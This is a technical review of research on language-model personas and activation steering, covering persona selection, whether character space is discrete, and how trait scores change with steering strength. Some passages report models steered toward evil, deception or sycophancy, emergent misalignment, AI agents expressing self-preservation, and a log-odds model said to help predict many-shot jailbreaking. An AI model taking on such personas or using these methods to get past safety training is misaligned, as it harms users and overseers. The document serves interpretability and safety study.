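*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a looser process than picking a persona and then writing the whole reply as that persona, which is what the persona-switching reading might suggest. It draws on a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, which treats a language model as a simulator and the characters it produces as "simulacra". The paper is mainly about base models.

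Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. So it had not settled on an object at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of character. At any point in a conversation, the model maintains what they call a superposition, meaning a probability distribution over all the characters who could have produced the text so far.

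In that case, a reply can begin as a mixture of characters and end as one. Suppose a frank character and a flatterer are equally probable, and that the frank one begins its reply with "Great" 10% of the time and the flatterer 90% of the time. The probability that the reply begins with "Great" is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. After that word, the flatterer's probability is 0.45/0.5, or 90%. After another word that the flatterer is nine times as likely to use, it is nearly 99%. Long replies should therefore separate into types more clearly than short ones, even if no persona was selected in advance.

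This account is compatible with either view, though people sometimes take it to favour separate characters. Shanahan and colleagues write of "an infinity of characters" and take no position on whether the model represents them explicitly. If the characters differ by degree, the same process narrows the distribution to a small range of degrees instead of a single persona.

The question also doesn't depend on whether personas have minds. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three views: realism, on which a model has the persona's mental states; simulationism, on which it simulates the persona; and the paper's own view, on which personas are fictional characters the model generates. Even if personas are fictional, they can be more or less sycophantic, just as real people can.

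### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues developed these ideas into an account of training called the persona selection model. A model that predicts human text well needs some representation of the people who wrote it and the characters in it. To predict a speech by Barack Obama, for instance, it needs some representation of Obama. Pretraining therefore produces a distribution over personas, including many possible versions of the Assistant, some helpful and others rude or manipulative.

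Each post-training example then works like evidence, raising the probability of personas that would respond that way and lowering the probability of the others. This explains some odd results. When researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, it also said that the United States has 38 states, presumably because someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

Post-training still leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant, and the conversation and random sampling both affect which one appears. Marks and colleagues say they do not claim that the Assistant is a single coherent persona across all contexts. They also leave open how much of an AI assistant's behaviour its persona explains.

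Trait directions are an important part of Marks and colleagues' evidence. In earlier research that they cite, features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm were strongly active on pretraining text in which people showed those traits, and injecting the features made the Assistant show the same traits. System prompts, examples in the conversation and training also shift the model's activations along persona vectors. Marks and colleagues infer that training can change a persona in much the same way as a prompt does, by changing what sort of character the text implies.

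This is good evidence that the Assistant draws on representations of human traits from pretraining. Marks and colleagues caution that the evidence may be somewhat one-sided, since the representations that models reuse may also be the easiest for researchers to interpret. It also doesn't show whether those representations are graded, because injecting a sycophancy feature could either make one character more sycophantic or make a sycophantic character more likely.

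The word "selection" suggests a choice from a list, and Marks and colleagues mention a "bank of personas" in one passage. Elsewhere they write that post-training selects a region of a persona space. Anthropic's short summary of the work describes post-training as "refining and fleshing out" the Assistant, roughly within the space of existing personas. Refining could mean eliminating candidates from a list or moving gradually to a more exact position.

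Updating on evidence also leaves open whether character is continuous or discrete. Suppose post-training includes ten conversations in which the user is wrong, and the Assistant gives in to the user in five of them. Suppose also that there are only two hypotheses, a frank Assistant that gives in 10% of the time and a flatterer that gives in 90% of the time. The ten conversations fit both equally well, so if the two were equally likely at first, they still are, and each will appear in half of later conversations. Now suppose instead that the hypotheses cover every rate from 0 to 100%, again equally likely at first. After the same ten conversations, the distribution peaks at 50%, and about 95% of it lies between 23% and 77%. Most later conversations will feature a moderately sycophantic Assistant. Both cases follow the persona selection model, and in both the overall rate of giving in is 50%.

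More generally, the persona selection model may be too flexible. One commenter on the post argued that it could have explained the opposite of many of the results cited in its favour, and asked for surprising predictions made in advance. A co-author of the post replied that the opposite of the bird-name result would have been hard to explain, and the commenter largely conceded that example. The request for advance predictions is still reasonable, and it applies more strongly to claims about discreteness, which are not part of the persona selection model.

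### Is the space of characters even, uneven or divided?

The best argument for a continuous space is probably that it can represent many characters compactly. Ten traits with five levels each allow 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, characters. A model could represent all of them with ten directions, whereas storing each one separately would take millions of entries. People in the training text also differ by degrees, so a model that could enact only a few fixed types would predict them badly. Even Beckmann and Butlin, who favour discrete personas, suggest that personas share most of their machinery, with a few directions reserved for their differences.

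*selection pressures on lm personas* likewise describes a "high-dimensional space of possible characters", which each piece of context narrows down. It also describes this space as uneven, because some characters are much more common in the training data or easier to generate. For example, AI agents that express a wish to preserve themselves are apparently also unusually likely to call themselves Nova. A commenter on Marks and colleagues' post proposed describing such a space by the distance between characters and how common each one is, and suggested that training moves a model towards characters that are both near and common.

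An uneven space can be hard to distinguish from one with gaps. If intermediate replies are a hundred times rarer than replies from either of two common characters, a researcher who collects 50 replies will probably see none in between.

Researchers can also assume continuity without testing it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps a "trait space" from the vectors for 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic". Every combination of traits has a position in a space like this, whether or not the model can enact it.

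Beckmann and Butlin make the most direct case for discreteness. They ask which entities associated with a language model, if any, we should regard as minds, and point out that any boundary between personas would be arbitrary if characters shaded smoothly into one another. They propose instead that there are regions with natural boundaries. A region is "privileged" if the model tends to end up there and "sticky" if the model is hard to move out of it. Small movements within a region are more like changes of mood than of character.

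Their view therefore allows for much continuous variation. They also distinguish personas from shallower roles. A model can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona, and research they cite found that convincing historical roles left the model's representations of truth largely intact. In another study, the Assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model in which researchers had induced the character more deeply did not. So a dose-response curve might be smooth because steering gradually changes a shallow role, even if the deeper personas are separate.

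The evidence for the regions themselves is weaker. Beckmann and Butlin describe a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B gradually takes on a persona that claims to be conscious, which they call Aura. They argue that the Assistant region is sticky because the model left it only under pressure from the user. But in a completely smooth space, a model would also stay where it was until something moved it. In a sticky region, it would actively resist being moved or tend to return. The model also drifted steadily away from the Assistant during the conversation, passing through the intermediate positions, at least along the one direction they measured.

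They have a better case for a malicious persona. Other researchers found that once a conversation had brought out this persona, it was difficult to steer the model back. They also cite emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model broadly malicious. Models trained on different datasets of this kind changed in highly similar directions, which is some evidence that they end up in the same place, although models can move in the same direction and stop at different points.

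Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on stated identity. They took a conversation in which Qwen had become Aura and edited the stored internal record of the model's earlier replies, which it uses when writing new ones. The edit shifted this record by about 15% towards the Assistant and left the text of the conversation unchanged. They then asked the model "who are you?" ten times. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. They also asked twelve more questions on topics such as experience and AI safety, with ten replies to each, and a judge rated the replies from 0 (fully Assistant) to 9 (fully Aura). The edit lowered the average rating from 5.5 to 2.1.

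The stated identity changed completely while the average score changed only partly. This is roughly what we would expect if the model had crossed a boundary between two personas, but it would also happen if the character had changed by degrees and the question about identity had two likely answers. Beckmann and Butlin describe the results as preliminary, and they report only one size of edit. They could test edits of 5% and 10% to see whether the model gives each answer some of the time or describes itself as something in between, and whether the replies that mention a ghost are also the ones that sound most like Aura on other questions.

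## How does behaviour change as steering gets stronger?

Researchers steer a model at a series of strengths and score its replies at each one to see whether its behaviour changes gradually or all at once. The scores often rise at first. After that, the shape of the curve depends on the trait, the vector and how researchers add it, and part of the curve often comes from strengths at which the model's replies are becoming incoherent.

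### Fifty behaviours in one model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. The behaviours included personality traits such as neuroticism, misalignment behaviours such as deception, stock characters such as a pirate, public figures such as Marie Curie, and matters of style such as writing in capital letters. For each behaviour, they computed a difference of means from 200 examples and added it at layer 15, at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated the replies from 0 to 100 on how strongly they showed the behaviour, how coherent they were and how relevant they were to the question.

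Trait expression rose at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths, and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths. For most behaviours, the trait score trended downwards across the full range, so many of the strengths tested were probably past the peak. A minority of behaviours, mostly stylistic ones, kept benefiting from stronger steering.

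The strength at which the effect peaks depends partly on the vector. When Bas and Novak computed a vector for a vegan persona from a small number of examples, its effect peaked at a low strength. With more examples, the effect kept growing and the replies stayed coherent up to higher strengths. A small sample contains accidental differences, for instance in topic, that cancel only in a larger one, and stronger steering amplifies these too. The distance between the two averages did not help predict which behaviours would steer well (its correlation with the average trait score across the 50 behaviours was −0.045).

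It is less clear which kinds of behaviour respond best, because the paper gives two rankings. In its discussion of the curves, stock characters and matters of style reach the highest peaks, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peak lower and decline sooner. In its comparison with prompting, personality traits have the highest average of the four groups with stated figures:

| Behaviours | Steering | Prompting the same model |
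|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The two rankings may reflect different steering strengths, but Bas and Novak do not reconcile them. Both rankings put public figures last, which Bas and Novak explain by saying that steering can adjust a disposition but cannot supply the facts of Marie Curie's life. This is a small difficulty for the persona-switching reading. The model plays public figures well when prompted to, but a vector made from the same prompts doesn't reliably bring them out, so steering does not simply switch the model to any character it can play.

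### Fifty-three traits in two models

Zeng and colleagues used persona vectors to audit 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Seventeen traits describe how a clinician might talk to a patient, such as empathy or premature reassurance. Eight concern teaching young children, and nine carrying out tasks as an agent. The other 19 are generic, including evil, sycophancy, sarcasm and the "Big Five" traits of personality psychology. The researchers steered each model at strengths of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, at five or more layers, usually with about 200 replies for each combination.

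They summarised each trait by two numbers. The baseline is the average trait score without steering. The gain is

Δ = (1/|L|) Σ (s₂.₅ − s₀)

where L is the set of layers they tested, |L| is the number of those layers, and s₂.₅ and s₀ are the average scores at one layer with strengths 2.5 and 0. They then sorted the traits into three classes:

- A trait is **natural** if its baseline is at least 70 and its gain is at most 10.
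- It is **steerable** if its baseline is below 70, its gain is at least 10, and the curve trends upwards at one layer or more.
- It is **intractable** if its baseline is below 70 and its gain is at most 10, or if the extraction method fails.

The table gives the number of steerable, natural and intractable traits, in that order.

| Domain | Qwen3-8B | Average gain | gpt-oss-20b | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
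| Clinician | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.39 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.56 |
| Generic | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.36 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.30 |
| Teaching | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.09 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.66 |
| Agentic | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.78 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.42 |

In total, 28 traits were steerable in Qwen and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. The generic count for gpt-oss-20b leaves out evil because extraction failed for that trait. Hyperbole had the largest gain in both models, at 42.28 in Qwen and 45.50 in gpt-oss-20b. In Qwen, impoliteness, rigid adherence to protocol and hallucination came next, each with a gain of about 40.

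Steering mostly brought out behaviour that developers would have trained the models to avoid. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the clinician traits as desirable and ten as undesirable. Six of the seven desirable traits were natural in both models, and none of the undesirable ones were. These ratings came from only one expert, but the pattern is plausible, and the agentic traits fit it too.

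However, these classes largely reflect how much room a trait has to rise. A trait with a baseline of 95 can gain at most 5 points. Zeng and colleagues could predict the class of 92.5% of Qwen's traits and 88.5% of gpt-oss-20b's almost entirely from the baseline. A flat curve for "goal-oriented" is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a direction for it. Subtracting the vector would be a better test, since a trait near the top of the scale has room to fall, but the audit includes no systematic sweep of negative strengths.

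Some traits fell when the researchers tried to strengthen them. Humour in gpt-oss-20b had a gain of −27.40, and emotional containment, the ability to stay calm when a patient is distressed, had a gain of −15.44. Steering could have caused these drops by making the replies incoherent, which would make jokes less funny, for example. Zeng and colleagues do not report how coherent these replies were.

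The gain also leaves out the shape of the curve, since it uses only the first and last strengths. Scores of 20, 28, 36, 44, 52 and 60 give a gain of 40, and so do scores of 20, 20, 20, 60, 60 and 60. Averaging over layers also hides differences between them. A trait that gains 50 points at one layer and nothing at four others has the same average gain, 10, as a trait that gains 10 points at all five. The strongest effects are most often at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. Moving the cut-off for the gain to 5 or 15 changed the class of up to ten traits per model, but changing the baseline cut-off by 5 points changed none.

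For the 22 traits with complete records from Zeng and colleagues, the average standard deviation of scores among replies at the same layer and strength rose from 12.23 without steering to 16.89 at a strength of 2.5. Steering therefore did not add the same amount to every reply's score, since that would have left the spread unchanged.

The most striking case is gpt-oss-20b steered towards evil with the vector from its fine-tuned copy, where the score peaked at 61.61 ± 44.42. The second figure appears to be a standard deviation. If so, it is close to the maximum of about 48.6 for scores between 0 and 100 with that average, which is reached only if every score is exactly 0 or 100. Most replies must therefore have been either very evil or hardly evil at all, even though the average suggests a moderately evil model. The model may have answered some questions maliciously and others harmlessly,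 or its answers to the same question may have varied between attempts.

### Counting what an agent does

The curves so far depend on a language model's ratings. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) counted actions instead. Yap steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. The model worked through 50 scenarios in which it could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user for help. Yap trained linear probes for five traits on sparse autoencoder features and converted the probes' weights into steering vectors.

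Without steering, the model mostly asked for help. Yap classes all other tool calls as proactive. The next table shows the average number of proactive calls per scenario and, in brackets, the share of scenarios with no tool calls of any kind.

| Strength | Autonomy | Deference | Tool-use eagerness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 (38%) | 0.30 (38%) | 0.30 (38%) |
| 1 | 0.88 (22%) | 0.44 (58%) | 0.72 (52%) |
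| 2 | 2.10 (30%) | 1.22 (46%) | 1.48 (58%) |
| 3 | 1.92 (36%) | 0.00 (100%) | 4.00 (26%) |
| 5 | 0.00 (100%) | not reported | not reported |

Yap describes autonomy and deference as smooth curves that rise and then drop sharply. The drop is clear, since at high strengths the model made no tool calls in any scenario, which a judge's scoring habits cannot explain. The smoothness is harder to establish from so few points, and the number of requests for help makes the autonomy curve look less gradual. Per scenario, the model asked for help 1.04 times without steering, 1.46 times at strength 1 and 0.12 times at strength 2. The initial increase could be due to chance, but the model almost stopped asking between strengths 1 and 2 instead of shifting steadily from asking to acting.

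The deference result is also odd because adding the deference vector made the model ask the user less often, although Yap counts asking as the sign of deference. Evidently, a vector can produce a regular curve without increasing the trait it's named after.

Yap reports a "phase transition", meaning a jump to a new kind of behaviour, in steering for tool-use eagerness. The share of scenarios with no tool calls rose to 58% at strength 2, then fell to 26% at strength 3, where 88% of the model's calls were web searches. But the average number of proactive calls rose by a factor of between two and three at every step, so whether behaviour appears to jump depends on the measure used.

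The average of 4.00 calls may also come from very few scenarios. Cohen's d fell from 0.63 at strength 2 to 0.39 at strength 3, even though the average more than doubled. Since d is measured in standard deviations, the standard deviation at strength 3 must have been about 13 calls if both figures are right. With only 200 proactive calls across 50 scenarios, at least one scenario must have had several dozen. So the "new mode" might partly be one or two sessions in which the model searched repeatedly. Yap also calls it a stable attractor, but did not test whether the behaviour persists when the steering stops.

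The remaining traits were persistence and risk calibration, a willingness to take bold or uncertain approaches. Steering along their vectors made the model ask for help less without making it do much else, a pattern Yap calls pure suppression. In the best condition for risk calibration, the number of proactive calls did not change and 70% of scenarios had no tool calls. The probe for risk calibration predicted its trait as accurately as the one for tool-use eagerness at the same layer, so a direction that tracks a trait well may still be useless for steering. Yap reports no results for random vectors, so any sufficiently large push might suppress tool use in this way.

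These shapes also depend on how Yap applied the vectors. The autonomy vector has a length of 10.58 and the deference vector a length of 28.54, so a strength of 3 moves the activation by about 32 for autonomy and 86 for deference. This could be one reason deference collapsed at a lower strength. But length doesn't explain everything, because a push of 53 along the autonomy vector stopped all tool calls, while a push of 57 along the deference vector, at a different layer, still increased them.

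Which tokens were steered mattered even more. At strength 2, the autonomy vector produced 2.10 proactive calls per scenario when Yap added it at every token, 1.16 when it was added only to the prompt, and 0.32 when it was added only to the reply, which is almost the same as with no steering. Yap concludes that the model's processing of the prompt determines whether it acts. Other researchers have changed traits in other models by steering only the reply, so this result may be specific to this model's unusual architecture or to tasks that depend on one early decision.

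### Is the falling part of the curve damage?

Strong steering may do harm by making the rest of the activation relatively small. In the toy model used earlier, the part of the activation at right angles to the trait direction carries all the other information the model needs. Without steering, that part is 57% as long as the whole activation. At a strength of 20, the activation is (15, 17), and that part is only 8% as long. If the next layer rescales its input, little information about the user's question is left. A real model has thousands of dimensions and many later layers, but the same effect would explain why relevance falls along with coherence.

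If trait expression falls mainly because steering damages the replies, a less damaging method should produce more of the trait before the replies become incoherent. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared several methods at the same level of coherence. For each method, they searched for strengths that gave an average coherence close to 80 out of 100, then estimated the trait score at exactly 80. They averaged the scores across evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

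| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Trained vector, one layer, strength varies by token | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| Trained vectors, all layers | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |

The trained vector was adjusted until the steered activations resembled those that a successful prompt produces. The second row uses this vector in the ordinary formula, h + αv, with the same strength at every token. Replacing the original v with the trained one added 33 points in the smaller Llama model and 39 in the larger one, but did not improve Qwen's score. Steering at all layers brought every model close to the top of the scale.

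These models can therefore show the traits very strongly and remain coherent. A model whose ordinary curve peaks at 50 may still be able to show the trait more strongly. Prompting confirms this, at least for the two Llama models, where it gave trait scores of 91.5 and 95.7. At the same coherence, steering with the difference of means reached only 28.9 and 30.2.

Heyman and Vandeputte also found a likely reason for the gap. A prompt that asks for sycophancy changes the activations a lot at some tokens and very little at others. The changes are largest at the ends of sentences and at points where the reply could become more or less sycophantic. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, even in the middle of a phrase that has no bearing on sycophancy.

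There are two reasons for caution. First, the vectors were trained on replies that judges had already rated as coherent and as showing the trait, so good ratings are partly built into the method. Second, better steering delays the damage but doesn't prevent it. Steering all layers with constant vectors seemed more prone to excessive steering than varying the strength by token.

Evidence from a different approach supports the same conclusion. The attention part of each layer consists of parallel units called heads. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found three heads in one layer that contributed strongly to every persona they tested. They suspected that adding a vector to the residual stream amplifies much unrelated information, so they steered only these heads and compared the results with steering at other sites. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on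 six personas, including evil, sycophantic, humorous and "loser". They tried both to produce and to suppress each persona, which gave 12 comparisons per model.

Steering the three heads gave the best trait scores at a coherence of 80 or more in 11 of the 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of the 12 for Llama. For example, when Qwen was steered to be more humorous, the average score attainable in that range was 60.7 with the heads and 17.8 with the residual stream at the end of the layer. The three exceptions for Llama were steering it to be more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. For hallucination, adding the vector to the residual stream just after the attention part scored 56.3, against 38.5 for the heads. So where the vector is added matters a great deal, but unrelated information in the residual stream cannot explain every case.

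Standard tests can fail to detect the damage. Izawa and colleagues also gave the steered models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scores fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the models no longer wrote coherent text. Choosing one letter is evidently much easier for a model than writing a paragraph. Coherence also fell faster when the researchers amplified a persona than when they suppressed it.

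Most of the decline at high strengths therefore seems to be damage, and how soon it begins depends heavily on the method. The decline doesn't count against the graded-character reading, because a model that can no longer write sentences has not become a less malicious character. But damage can also contribute to the rise in trait scores. In Bas and Novak's results, coherence was already falling while trait scores were still rising. Coherence averaged 49.3 across all behaviours with steering and about 88 with prompting.

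The confusion that strong steering can cause matters most for hallucination, because a confused model will make false statements whether or not the vector has anything to do with hallucination. Bas and Novak found that steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points compared with prompting, and they treat this as a sign that hallucination is easy to amplify. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the increase comes from confusion. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their audit lacks this comparison.

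### What the scores can do to a curve

A 10-point difference in a judge's scores may not represent the same change in behaviour everywhere on the scale. Suppose one judge gives five increasingly sycophantic replies scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. A stricter judge might give them 5, 10, 25, 60 and 90, which turns a straight line into a curve that starts slowly and then steepens. Both judges put the replies in the same order, and that order is easier to trust than the shape of the curve. It is reassuring that gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4.1-mini produced similar curves for three traits, but two language models may share the same scoring biases. In the audit, gpt-oss-20b also rated its own replies.

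An intermediate score can reflect the judge's uncertainty rather than intermediate behaviour. Bas and Novak combined the probabilities that their judge assigned to different numbers. If they took a weighted average, a judge that gave equal probability to 20 and 80 would produce a score of 50 for a reply that might itself be either frank or sycophantic. Zeng and colleagues avoided this by asking for one whole number.

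Bas and Novak also treated a rating as missing if the judge refused to give one or put too little probability on numbers. Replies are often garbled at high strengths, so the average there could leave out some of the worst ones. They acknowledge that a judge may prefer a caricature to a subtle, realistic display of a trait. For example, a reply that mentions the user's genius in every sentence is easier to recognise as sycophantic than one that drops a valid objection. Such a preference would raise scores at high strengths and make mild sycophancy look like none.

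Averaging over prompts can also hide jumps. If the replies to five prompts switched from a score of 0 to 100 at strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the average would rise by 20 points at each of these strengths, from 0 to 100. Different prompts probably do have different thresholds, since a model needs less steering to praise a decent poem than a dreadful one.

### How common are smooth curves?

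Smooth rises seem to be common for traits that a model does not already show. In the audit, about half of the traits (28 of 53) were steerable in Qwen3-8B and about a third (18) in gpt-oss-20b. These are generous estimates of how many traits have smooth curves, because a trait counts as steerable based on its gain and an upward trend, and a curve with a jump can have both. Yap counts two smooth curves out of five, and each covers only two or three steps before the model stops acting. Zeng and colleagues themselves argue that a slider is a poor metaphor for a persona vector, since many traits hardly change under steering.

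Behaviour changes smoothly from zero steering up to some point before the model loses coherence. That point has no general value in units of steering strength, because it depends on the vector's length, the layer, the tokens and the number of examples behind the vector. A coherence score of about 80 is a more useful limit, because below it a change in the trait score is hard to separate from a general decline in the replies. Within that limit, a difference of means took the two Llama models to about half of full expression, while the best methods took them nearly all the way. How behaviour changes between those two levels of expression is mostly unknown, because Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods at fixed levels of coherence and did not try to trace the path from weak to strong expression.

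Even within that range, the evidence for smoothness is coarse. Zeng and colleagues spaced their strengths 0.5 apart, and Bas and Novak began at a strength of 1. If a model's behaviour changed abruptly between two neighbouring strengths, the plotted curve would just look steep there. Researchers could look for such changes by increasing the strength in much smaller steps and collecting many replies to one prompt at each step.

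## Can switching between two fixed personas produce a smooth curve?

Switching between two fixed personas can produce a smooth curve if steering changes the probability of each persona smoothly. In the earlier example of a frank persona and a flatterer, the flatterer wrote 25 more replies in every hundred at each step, but the example didn't explain why the proportions would change that way. Bigelow and colleagues propose that such changes occur because each unit of steering strength adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of one persona. The resulting formula closely predicts the answers of several models. However, a single character that changed gradually could give the same answers on average.

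### From log-odds to an S-shaped curve

The log-odds of an event with probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), using the natural logarithm. They are 0 when p is 50%, about 1 at 73%, 2 at 88% and 3 at 95%. Below 50% they are negative, reaching −3 at about 5%. The sigmoid function turns log-odds x back into a probability:

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Equal steps in log-odds produce unequal steps in probability. Going from −5 to −4 raises the probability from 0.7% to 1.8%, while going from −0.5 to 0.5 raises it from 38% to 62%. So if an event's log-odds rise in a straight line, its probability follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, steepens around 50% and levels off near 100%.

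Bigelow and colleagues consider a target persona, such as a psychopath, and its complement, which covers every way of behaving that does not match the target. A model has some degree of "belief" in the target, by which they mean a probability. They assume that a logistic classifier could read this belief from the activation h:

log-odds of the target = w·h + b₀

Here w is a list of weights, w·h is its dot product with the activation, and b₀ is a constant. Steering at strength m along the persona's direction d replaces h with h + m·d, so the log-odds become

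w·(h + m·d) + b₀ = (w·h + b₀) + m(w·d)

The part in the first brackets is the log-odds without steering, which we can call b. The rest is the strength multiplied by a constant, w·d, which we can call a. The probability of the target persona is then

p = σ(a·m + b)

Bigelow and colleagues assume that w and d point in the same direction, but the calculation works for any pair with a positive dot product. It also requires the classifier to stay accurate on the unusual activations that steering produces, and they expect the classifier to become inaccurate when m is large.

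### Adding examples to the prompt

A user can also bring out a persona by filling the prompt with earlier exchanges in which the assistant answered as that persona would. Bigelow and colleagues treat these examples as evidence. In Bayesian reasoning, the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal its starting log-odds plus a term for how strongly the evidence favours it. Bigelow and colleagues propose that examples change the evidence term and steering changes the starting log-odds, so the two effects should add.

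An ideal reasoner would give every example the same weight, and the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. In practice, language models gain less from each further example. Bigelow and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the evidence by N^(−α), which gives their full model:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The constant γ sets the weight of the evidence. The α in this formula is an exponent, not a steering strength, and it controls how quickly further examples lose value. If α is 0.5, a hundred examples count for only ten times as much as one.

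The probability of an answer that matches the persona is the sigmoid of this whole expression. One equation in the paper has minus signs in front of these terms, which with the standard sigmoid would make the probability fall as evidence accumulates. The signs make sense with the reversed sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^x), that appears in an appendix. This report uses the standard sigmoid, which agrees with the paper's definition of the log-odds and with its final model.

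The persona becomes more likely than its complement when the log-odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the number of examples at which this happens:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

If a = 1.5, b = −3, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, for example, the crossover without steering comes at 3² = 9 examples. Steering at a strength of 1 lowers it to 1.5² = 2.25, so three examples are enough, while a strength of −1 raises it to 4.5² = 20.25. At a strength of 2, the persona has even odds without any examples. A modest change in steering can therefore make a previously ineffective prompt effective. Bigelow and colleagues suggest this could help predict many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user overcomes a model's safety training with a long series of examples of bad behaviour.

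### How well does the formula fit?

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 questions. Three sets cover the "dark triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each question, the model reads a statement and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it would say it. "Yes" matches the persona on half the questions and "No" on the other half, so a vector that only made the model more likely to answer "Yes" would not raise the overall rate of matching answers.

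They took the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from the model's output, so the results do not depend on a judge's ratings. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B, which they steered at layer 12 with a difference of means. They chose the layer by trial, because steering had a clear effect in only one or a few layers. They used 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples. Between steering strengths of −1 and 1, they increased the strength in steps of 0.1, which makes a hidden jump in the averages much less likely than in the earlier, coarser experiments.

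For each combination of strength and prompt length, they averaged the probability of a matching answer over 100 random sequences of examples, each with a randomly chosen question. They then fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α to the resulting 725 averages for each persona. To test the fit, they left out about three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the missing averages from the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98, averaged over the five personas.

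| Model | Correlation for all averages | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not reported |

The larger Llama model began to match the personas after only a few examples. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent the personas in a non-linear way or not at all, or that their method may have produced a poor vector for it.

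The formula predicts 725 averages with four constants, so it describes something real, especially about how steering and examples combine. But the correlations are easier to achieve than they look. With many examples, the probability stays close to 1 at most strengths, so a large share of the averages are nearly the same, and any formula that puts the rise in the right place will correlate well with them. Most of the omitted strengths also lay between strengths that the researchers had kept. The researchers did not test whether a different S-shaped formula would predict the answers as well.

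For Llama-3.1-8B, the fit holds only for strengths from −3 to 3 with the dark-triad personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 with the other two. Beyond those ranges, the rate of matching answers moves towards 50%, even after many examples. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that as steering becomes extremely strong, a transformer's output depends less and less on the prompt and eventually reflects only the steering vector. A model in that state would answer every question the same way, and so match the persona on exactly half of them, because half the matching answers are "Yes" and half are "No". This would be a simpler explanation of the 50% rate than an even split between two personas.

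### A frank persona and a flatterer again

The formula can explain a smooth sycophancy curve. Suppose a frank persona always scores 5 for sycophancy, a flatterer always scores 90, and the log-odds of the flatterer are −3 + 1.5m. Then the average score is 5 + 85p, where p is the flatterer's probability.

| Steering strength | Log-odds of the flatterer | Probability of the flatterer | Average score |
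|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 4.7% | 9.0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 18.2% | 20.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0% | 47.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 81.8% | 74.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 95.3% | 86.0 |

As in the earlier example, the average rises smoothly even though no reply is intermediate. A researcher who tested only strengths of 1, 2 and 3 would find a straight line, because the average rises by 27 points at each step.

How gradual the curve looks depends on a, the amount each unit of strength adds to the log-odds. For the flatterer's probability to rise from 10% to 90%, its log-odds must rise by about 4.4. This takes 2.9 units of strength with a = 1.5, and 0.29 with a = 15. If an experiment increased the strength in steps of 0.5, the second curve would look like a sudden switch, even though the two personas are the same in both cases. So the steepness of the curve is not evidence for or against separate personas.

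In the yes/no experiments, a single run of the network produces the probabilities of both answers, so the model is not giving whole replies as one persona or the other. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 50%, this is a blend of what two characters would say on the persona-switching reading, as in Shanahan and colleagues' account of role play. On the graded-character reading, it is the answer of one character who is undecided about the statement. The probability alone does not favour either reading.

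### S-shaped curves without personas

A language model can produce a sigmoid even if it has no personas at all. Its last step, the softmax, turns each token's logit into a probability by raising e to the power of the logit and dividing by the total for all tokens. If y and n are the logits for "Yes" and "No", and we ignore all other tokens, then

p(Yes) = e^y/(e^y + e^n) = σ(y − n)

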